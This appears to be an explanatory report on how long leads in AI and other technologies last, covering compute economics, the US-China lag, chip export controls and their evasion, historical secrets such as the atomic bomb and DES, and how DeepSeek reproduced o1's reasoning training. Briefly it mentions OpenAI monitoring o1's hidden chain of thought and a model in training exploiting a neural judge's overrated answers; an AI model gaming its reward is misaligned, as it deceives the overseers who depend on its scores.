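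Improvements in either make it cheaper to reach a given level of performance, which is called the *access effect*. Training a program to recognise pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The improvements also let the same money buy a better model, which is called the *performance effect*. Anyone who spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a far better program than the $5 one.

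Suppose a company spends $100 million to train a model with a new capability, and the cost of that capability falls by two-thirds every year. A second company with $11 million can afford it after two years, and a university group with $100,000 after a little over six. Meanwhile, the first company, still spending $100 million, has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can afford. The largest spenders therefore reach each new level first, but smaller ones eventually reach it too.

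Pilz and colleagues discuss several factors that can change the size of the leader's advantage. If performance has a ceiling, the others catch up once the leader reaches it, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which were over 99% accurate by the early 2000s. If the leader keeps raising its budget, it pulls further ahead. OpenAI, for example, spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.

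In the model, everybody benefits from better algorithms, but the leading developers have become reluctant to publish theirs. Their secrecy slows the access effect for everyone else, while the leader keeps the full performance effect.

### Whether the gap closes depends on the measure

Even without a hard ceiling, there is an argument that cheap models must eventually catch up. Gundlach and colleagues made it in 2025, and Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, restate it and test its limits. They imagine one developer with a fixed budget and another that raises its budget exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. A model's prediction error *L* falls with its effective compute *C*, which is raw compute multiplied by the gains in efficiency:

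*L* = *A* · *C*^(−α), with α between 0 and 1

The difference between the two developers' errors rises at first, then shrinks towards zero because both errors do, even though the frontier developer's advantage in compute grows without limit. Under a common estimate of α, halving the error takes about 90 times the compute.

The conclusion changes if one measures the length of the tasks a model can complete instead of its error rate. Suppose a task has many steps and a model fails at each step with probability ε. The longest task it completes half of the time has about 0.69/ε steps. At first the cheap model fails at 2% of steps and the frontier model at 1%, so they can handle 35 and 69 steps. Later the failure rates fall to 0.2% and 0.1%, and the models can handle 347 and 693 steps. The gap in task length has grown tenfold, even though the difference in accuracy has fallen from 1 percentage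 point to 0.1.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that if a measure has an upper limit, like a test scored out of 100%, the gap always closes eventually. They also prove that if the measure has no limit, then under a mild condition the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log *C*). This function grows extremely slowly, increasing by about 2% when compute rises a hundredfold, from 10^25 to 10^27 operations.

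A chess program on a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so the gap between programs no longer matters to someone who only wants to beat humans. It still matters when two programs play each other, because the stronger one wins. Military and commercial competition is often like a match between programs, in that the result depends on the difference between the rivals.

The theorem describes the long run and is of little use for predicting the next few years. It also assumes that some progress reaches everybody. Secrecy could slow a follower considerably, but as long as some methods keep spreading, the gap on a measure with an upper limit still closes.

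### China's lag is shorter than its compute suggests

The compute account makes a prediction about China. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes on AI risks, puts America's AI computing power at about 16 times China's, and the lag of the best Chinese models at six and a half months. If compute determined everything, the lag would be

lag in years = log(*R*) / log(*g*)

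where *R* is the leader's advantage in compute and *g* is the factor by which effective compute at the frontier grows each year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold advantage gives log 16 / log 5 = 1.7 years, or about 21 months.

Followers also benefit from shared gains in efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the expected lag falls to about 12 months. The 809-model study found roughly that rate, estimating shared progress at 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, which expected a lag of 13 months from compute alone.

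By the same formula, with *g* at 15, a secret method that doubles a developer's compute efficiency gives it an advantage of about three months, and one that multiplies efficiency by ten gives it about ten months, as long as no rival learns of the method.

China's actual lag of six and a half months is about half of what its compute would predict, and would fit an American compute advantage of about four to one. Part of the difference may come from treating a country's stock of chips as though it all went into one training run. Sources also differ on what the 16-fold figure compares. 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries, while ChinaTalk applies it to their top AI developers and includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

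Developers divide their chips among training, experiments and serving customers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a fivefold American advantage in computing power to yield a lead of only three to six months, and notes that both countries spread their chips over many companies and uses. But if both divided their chips the same way, the advantage would still be fivefold. It would shrink only if Chinese developers put a larger share into training than American developers do, or concentrated that share on fewer models.

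Chinese developers may well use a larger share of their chips for training than American ones do. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in a week as ByteDance's chatbot has in a month, according to 80,000 Hours, and serving users takes chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Chinese companies trained strong models but had too few chips to serve them, so Moonshot's Kimi K2 ran slowly for its users. If Chinese developers use half of their chips for training and American ones use a quarter, the 16-fold American advantage becomes eightfold, and the expected lag falls from 12 months to about nine.

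Followers also save by coming second. According to ChinaTalk, IFP attributes about half of the 13 months to distillation. ChinaTalk adds that a developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less, and knows which techniques have already worked.

Chinese developers might also have better methods. Brookings argues that distillation doesn't fully explain their progress and points to real innovations in their published papers. But the 809-model study doesn't suggest that they are unusually efficient. DeepSeek has the lowest multiple of the ten companies, and Alibaba's is slightly below OpenAI's, although the uncertainty about OpenAI's makes that comparison weak. ChinaTalk is also sceptical, arguing that developers with more compute can run more experiments and so should find at least as many improvements.

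Finally, the lag may be longer than Epoch AI's average of seven months (with a range of four to 14), because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds two months to allow for unreleased American models.

### Export controls: denying the chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. Export controls can hold back a rival even if it already knows the methods that secrecy would protect, so they are a natural policy if computing power determines who reaches the frontier. Governments can license and trace chips because they are physical objects, but smugglers can relabel them and people can use them remotely.

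The controls have had gaps for much of their history. Nvidia made small changes to its chips to stay within the 2022 limits, and according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the resulting A800 and H800 enabled DeepSeek's rise. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, switched to a limit based on performance density. RAND also estimates that illicit production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023.

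Renting was an even simpler way around the rules. The 2023 rules barred shipping chips to other countries for an entity headquartered in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that they didn't expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that the White House later said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

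American policy has at times backed away from stricter controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry.

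On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against renting. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at about 750 H100s. At the usual eight chips per server, the 300 servers in Malaysia would have held about 2,400 chips, well above the threshold.

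The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, and existing arrangements have a 90-day transition period. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals.

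Supporters of the controls start from how few chips China can make. The United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China does, according to 80,000 Hours. IFP expects that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, won't have a chip that matches the H200 before late 2027. McGuire argues that distillation replaces only part of the training process, so cutting off compute would make the copied part less useful. Anthropic also says that a shortage of compute is what holds Chinese developers back, but it competes with them and would gain from tighter controls.

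Enforcement has worked in some places. Malaysia began to require export permits after Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The rental rule may also be having an effect already. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, has postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips, and suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. But American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

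Critics doubt that the controls can work for long. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, argues that better algorithms can make up for missing hardware. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has argued that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, a view that also favored his company's sales. DeepSeek is now moving its software to Huawei's chips, as Huang's argument would predict. The theorem of Fogelson and colleagues implies that if China's effective compute keeps growing exponentially, the controls can only delay China in any capability that has an upper limit.

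Chips bought before the export controls also keep working. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 of what were then Nvidia's most advanced chips by mid-2022, before the first controls.

80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. If stricter controls deprived China of all of those chips, the American advantage in computing power would triple, from 16-fold to 48-fold. By the formula above, the lag would grow by only about five months, because it depends on the logarithm of that advantage.

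## Older secrets: the atomic bomb, public-key cryptography and industrial know-how

Export controls on chips have a precedent in the 1940s, when the United States tried to keep the atomic bomb to itself by guarding the design and keeping uranium out of Soviet hands. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Soviet agents had passed on key parts of the design before the American test, but the Soviet Union still took four more years to build and test a bomb.

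### The atomic bomb

Much of the physics behind the atomic bomb was public. Early in the war Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, published a method for calculating how much material an explosive chain reaction needs. He and Otto Frisch then worked out in a confidential memorandum that a bomb would take kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, started from the same published paper and calculated a figure of 10 kilograms in 1941. The historian David Holloway tells this story in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) and stresses that physicists in several countries were pursuing the same research.

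At first, stolen documents made little difference. In July 1941 a British committee reported that an atomic bomb was feasible within a few years, and a spy got the report to Moscow by October. Nobody there acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, but by early 1945 it still employed no more than about 1,000 people.

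Stalin already knew about the American project, and his agents had reported that a test was coming, but he made the bomb his country's highest priority only after he saw what it did to Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, he set up a special committee with almost unlimited resources.

Spies then saved the Soviet scientists a lot of work. Plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own, which can set off a bomb too early and ruin the explosion. The Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test, so they learned of this problem from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. Fuchs also described the plutonium bomb in detail, and the Soviet designers copied it because they were in a hurry. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote that espionage let them "bypass many very labor-intensive phases", according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

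The Soviet bomb programme needed mines and factories, which no document could replace. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it, and over 200,000 in construction. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But once uranium became valuable, Soviet prospectors found it in places where nobody had looked.

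The physical work also caused the longest delays. The first plutonium production reactor had to shut down for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. But Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought this had saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

Historians disagree about how much time spying saved. Carnegie Corporation of New York reports that Holloway puts it at "months or even years". *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a post by MiGFlug, a company that sells fighter jet flights, gives the historians' estimate as one to two years. If that is right, the American lead would have lasted five or six years without the spies, and most of that lead came from the time it took to build the plants and find the uranium.

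Part of the disagreement comes from what people had expected. In 1945 many Western politicians and military men thought the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb, according to The New York Review of Books. In 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to MiGFlug. The bomb came four years before that date, which made spying an obvious explanation, but two years after the date Kurchatov had originally promised, 1947. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though probably more slowly.

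On the Soviet side, Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his scientists where his information came from, and many believed until the late 1980s that they had done the work themselves. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years.

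The hydrogen bomb is a better test of what Soviet scientists could do alone. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American design, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem. Zeldovich's group saw the stolen design, while Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. Sakharov's own design was the first the Soviet Union tested, in August 1953.

The United States had tested a much more powerful type in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its equivalent three years later. Holloway believes that Soviet scientists worked out this design themselves. They had inferred from the size of the American explosions that the Americans probably had something similar. Public news also influenced the Soviet program. Beria had ignored his scientists' recommendation to build a hydrogen bomb until President Truman announced in early 1950 that the United States would build one,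 and Stalin signed the orders within a month of that announcement.

### Public-key cryptography

Some secrets need no factories at all. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to agree on a secret key, and somebody had to deliver it safely. Public-key cryptography removes this step. In one version, the two people openly agree on two numbers, say 23 and 5. One of them secretly picks 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The other secretly picks 15 and sends 19, worked out in the same way. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power and takes the remainder again:

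19^6 mod 23 = 2 and 8^15 mod 23 = 2

Both now have the same key, 2, which they never sent. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, and could easily find the key by trial and error. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the key on an ordinary computer.

James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote in 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ published nothing. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and the key-exchange method shown above, which Williamson had already found. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which was essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ was therefore six years ahead on the idea, four on RSA and two on the key exchange.

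GCHQ seems to have gained very little from its head start. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that its mathematicians did not see their discovery as a way to solve the problem of distributing keys, and did not think of digital signatures. That problem is much less obvious to a military organisation, which controls who its members are and can send couriers to them, than to somebody who wants to protect messages between businesses and private people who have never met. Diffie and Hellman's ideas now underlie most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

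GCHQ revealed its work on public-key cryptography only in 1997, when the method had been public for 21 years. By then GCHQ could still claim credit, but the work no longer gave it an advantage. Singh (1999) notes in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* that Ross Anderson, a British security researcher, questioned the claim. Diffie accepted it, according to *Going to war over prime numbers* in Times Higher Education, which describes six GCHQ papers written between 1970 and 1987.

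### A method of attack that stayed secret for about 15 years

Another cryptographic secret of the same decade lasted much longer. In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed a cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The design was public, but IBM did not explain why it had chosen certain parts of it. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that they had known since at least 1974 of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called *differential cryptanalysis*, and had built DES to resist it.

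DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round it combines part of the message with part of the key, and replaces the result using eight lookup tables. The combining operation, written ⊕, compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. An attacker who doesn't know the key *k* can still follow the difference between two messages *a* and *b*, because the key cancels out:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

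For a given difference between two inputs, the tables produce some output differences more often than others. In one table, a certain input difference produces one particular output difference in 8 of 32 possible pairs. The attacker chooses many pairs of messages with a suitable difference, has the victim's machine encrypt them, and looks for pairs whose encrypted versions differ in the predicted way. The attacker can then use those pairs to work out parts of the key.

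IBM's designers chose tables in which no prediction succeeds for more than 8 of 32 pairs, or a quarter of them. They also arranged the cipher so that a difference must pass through many tables. If it passes through ten, the chance that every prediction is right is at most (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. To break the full cipher this way, an attacker would need the victim to encrypt about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages, more than a million gigabytes of data.

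IBM kept quiet after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. According to Coppersmith, publishing the design rules would have revealed the attack and weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard* cites the journalist Steven Levy, who wrote that the NSA had asked IBM to keep quiet.

Outsiders found the method between 1988 and 1990, after it had been secret for at least 14 to 16 years. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to attack FEAL, a Japanese cipher, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had been working on it since 1988 and soon published several papers. Their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, presents the method as a new type of attack.

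Few people could have leaked it. Coppersmith lists ten IBM developers, not counting several consultants and the NSA's advisers. Few outsiders were looking for it, although the same small research community had taken only two to six years to reinvent public-key cryptography. Demand may explain the difference, since businesses needed a way to share keys, while hardly anyone outside governments needed a better way to break ciphers. Academic researchers had more reason to look once companies published new ciphers for them to attack.

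An attack also leaves no product for a rival to examine. The secret did shape DES, and researchers recovered several of the design rules from its published tables. But because IBM kept silent, many people suspected it was hiding a weakness, and some looked for a flaw rather than the strength it was actually hiding.

### How quickly companies learn about each other's work

Commercial secrets usually don't last as long. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally learned in detail how the product or process worked within about a year of its development.

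The internet doesn't seem to have made leaks much faster. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, asked small and medium-sized companies in Flanders similar questions in 2014. Of the 423 companies in their sample, 65% reported that important research decisions had leaked to competitors. The average delay was about 15 months, which is within Mansfield's range. But only 82 companies gave a time, and many found the question hard to answer. Companies also can't report leaks they never noticed.

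Of the Flemish companies, 46% said competitors had imitated their products or processes in the previous ten years, on average 19 months after launch. According to the paper's text, 67% of these imitations came within 18 months, but the figures in its table add up to 56%. Companies whose decisions had leaked were about 17 percentage points more likely to report imitation.

Some knowledge gets out through engineers. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of what engineers need to know is too specialised for anyone to publish. They can work it out themselves, which takes time, or ask someone who already knows, and the people most likely to know often work for a competitor. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen also found more leaks at companies that brought in more outside research consultants.

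A company can know about a rival's product without being able to make it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes an earlier study of 48 new products. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long. The figures varied widely, and for about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development. This was often because the innovator had experience that rivals couldn't get from a patent or by examining the product.

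These figures allow a rough estimate of what it is worth to hide a project. If the innovator needs *T* months to develop a product, and a rival starts *d* months after the innovator and needs *r* times as long, then

lead = *d* + *rT* − *T*

Suppose development takes 36 months. A rival that hears of the project after 15 months and needs only 70% as long as the innovator will finish about 4 months behind. Without a finished product to study, it might need the full 36 months and finish 15 months behind. But if it learns nothing until a year after the launch, it starts 48 months late and finishes about 37 months behind, even at the faster pace. Secrecy about the project's existence would therefore add roughly two years or more to the lead.

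Companies could patent their inventions instead, but patents often fail to stop imitators. In Mansfield's sample, competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, and by about 30% for prescription drugs. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose what it had kept secret.

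Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed research executives in more than 100 manufacturing industries about how firms protect their innovations. A follow-up survey in the 1990s found that manufacturers in most industries relied most on secrecy and being first, and least on patents. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) used US Census surveys from 2008 to 2015 and found that companies still considered patents on inventions less important, on average, than other forms of protection.

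This finding is compatible with Mansfield's conclusion that firms generally prefer patents to secrecy where both are possible, because a company can patent a product and still keep quiet about how it makes it. Even carmakers, which told Mansfield that none of their inventions depended on patents, patented about 60% of those they could. Manufacturing methods are particularly suited to secrecy, since a patent holder can hardly tell what a competitor does inside its own factory. Methods for training an AI model are suited to secrecy for the same reason.

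### Four conditions to check

How long these secrets lasted depended on how many people knew them, how many rivals were working on the same problem, how visible the result was, and what physical inputs a rival needed.

| Secret | People who knew | Rivals at work | Visible result | Physical inputs | Time until others had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A large laboratory, including at least four spies | Several countries | A destroyed city | Uranium, reactors, factories | 4 years |
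| Public-key cryptography | A few mathematicians | A few academics | None | Almost none | 2–6 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About ten IBM developers, consultants and the NSA | Very few before 1988 | DES, which people misread | Almost none | At least 14–16 years |
| New commercial product | Staff and consultants | Direct competitors | The product itself | Varies | 19 months on average in Flanders, if imitated |

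In a simple model, the expected life of a secret is inversely proportional to the number of rivals trying to discover it. If one research group would take *T* years on average to discover a method, with the same chance of success at any time, then the first of *n* such groups working independently would find it after an average of *T*/*n* years. A secret that would last 15 years on average against one group would last a year and a half against ten. Real groups aren't independent, since they read the same papers and react to the same events. The first discovery may therefore come later than it would if they were independent, but once one group succeeds, others may soon follow.

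Most of these conditions look unfavourable for AI developers. Many companies are working on the same problems, and their researchers can change employers. A released model is a visible result, and even an unreleased one stays hidden only as long as employees and business partners don't talk about it.

How much physical inputs matter depends on the rival. A training method is useful only to those who have the chips and data to apply it. The leading companies already have both, so for them a leaked method is like public-key cryptography, which anyone who knew the idea could use. A university that learned the same method would be more like the Soviet Union in 1945, which had much of the bomb's design but no uranium. Stolen weights would be more valuable to the university than a stolen method, because someone else has already paid for the training.

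AI companies also differ from the academics who ended the secrets of GCHQ and IBM. Diffie, Hellman, Biham and Shamir published what they found, so a single discovery informed everyone. A company that rediscovers a competitor's training method has good reason to hide it too. The competitor then loses its lead over that company, but both stay ahead of everyone else.

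## GPT-4 and o1: two secret recipes and how long they lasted

OpenAI has twice sold a new capability to the public while keeping its method secret. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and remained the most capable released model for about a year. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which reasons at length before it answers. About four months later DeepSeek published a comparable model, along with the method for producing it.

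### GPT-4: known methods on a new scale

GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it appeared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 86.4%, while the best language model from any other developer scored 70.7%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and the best rival 26.2%. OpenAI published these scores in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) but withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

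OpenAI did confirm the outline of how it built GPT-4, and rivals already knew the methods. GPT-4 is a Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had published in 2017. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then tuned it using people's ratings of its answers.

OpenAI also gave its rivals useful information. Prediction error was known to fall along a curve as training compute grows. OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. The published chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not the amounts. But a rival deciding whether to pay for a huge training run now knew that the curve still held at that scale.

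Outsiders had to guess the rest. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) inferred from OpenAI's chart that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion weights and needed about 28 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual rule (six times weights times tokens), training would have taken 2.9 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25, about 140 times fewer. OpenAI has confirmed neither figure, nor any of the other accounts of GPT-4's design. A developer who believed the first estimate would have thought GPT-4 was out of reach, so the secrecy may have discouraged some rivals as well as depriving them of details.

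To match GPT-4, a rival needed thousands of chips, a very large collection of text, and people who had trained big models before. Anthropic had such people from the start, because its founders had worked on GPT-3 and on scaling research at OpenAI. xAI's early team also included a former OpenAI researcher. Raising the money, setting up the chips and running the training also takes months.

GPT-4's lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index ended after eleven and a half months, on 29 February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it by about one point. GPT-4's score of 126.0 has an interval from 121.5 to 134.0, so a rival could have caught up earlier or later than this. That score is also for the March 2023 version. OpenAI's June 2023 update scored only 121.8, so comparing rivals with it gives a smaller lead.

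GPT-4's hidden design probably mattered less than chips and experience. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which outperformed the original GPT-4 with a plain, well-known design. OpenAI's secrecy may have led rivals to try some approaches that failed, but they could match GPT-4 without learning what OpenAI had done.

### o1 and the hidden reasoning

Since 2022 researchers had known that models do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, instead of answering immediately. OpenAI added *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that trains o1 to use its chain of thought productively, but doesn't explain how the algorithm works. It reports that o1 ranked in the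 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 students in the US in a qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad.

Users could see only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the original. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, which works only if the model can express its thoughts freely. OpenAI therefore didn't train the reasoning to follow its content rules, and it didn't want to show users text that might break them. It also cited "competitive advantage", which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took to mean preventing other developers from training on the reasoning. Willison, who builds software on these models, objected to the decision because he wants to see how they reach an answer.

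### How DeepSeek did it

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, and a later version, expanded during peer review, adds details on cost and data.

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, an ordinary language model with 671 billion weights, and gave it problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set format so that a program could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model also earned a reward for placing its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the answers, because a model in training tends to find answers that such a judge overrates.

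The learning algorithm is called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward *r* with the others in the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward, leaving out the reward for format, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets *A* = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

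Training then adjusts the weights to increase the average over the group of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *A*) − *βD*

Here *ρ* is how many times more likely the adjusted model is to write this answer than the model that originally wrote it. Raising *ρ* for a good answer increases the total, but the clip function caps the gain once *ρ* reaches 1 + *ε*, which keeps a single lucky answer from changing the model too much. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and *β* sets how heavily that is penalized. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over a long run.

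GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, PPO, which usually needs a second network about as large as the model itself to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. In a test on a smaller model, Guo and colleagues found that a carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well, so GRPO mainly saved computing power and effort.

The first run produced a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples in this run, only the instruction to reason first and then answer. At each of the 10,400 steps, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly stopped to check and correct its work. But it hadn't learned to reason from nothing, because, as Guo and colleagues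 acknowledge, V3-Base had already seen a lot of reasoning in the mathematics and code in its training data.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use, because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and added four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero had written the originals, and DeepSeek's annotators and its V3 model had rewritten them.
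2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an additional reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model solve many problems, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on all of them.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also covered general requests. For helpfulness and safety it had to use neural networks as judges after all, and it limited the helpfulness and safety training to the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

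*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that reasoning skills are fragile at first, so DeepSeek trained them with checkable rewards and added less reliable judges only once the skills were secure.

These stages barely improved the model's mathematics. Its AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first stage and ended at 79.8%, just above R1-Zero's. Its score on ArenaHard, which imitates everyday requests, rose from 53.6 to 92.3. The simplest part of the method therefore produced most of the reasoning ability, and the rest made the model usable as a product.

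### How close R1 came to o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had difficulty using the model from mainland China.

| Test | What it measures | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
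| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA | Factual knowledge | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on problems whose answers a program can check but fell behind on factual knowledge, which this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't supply. Its results also held up on new problems. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release, R1 solved 75% and o1 solved 80%.

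The May 2025 update of R1 scores 142.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 16 points above GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the update took 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. By then, however, OpenAI had released o3, which scored 147.3.

### The $294,000 and the question of copying

According to Guo and colleagues, training R1 used 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $294,000: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1 itself.

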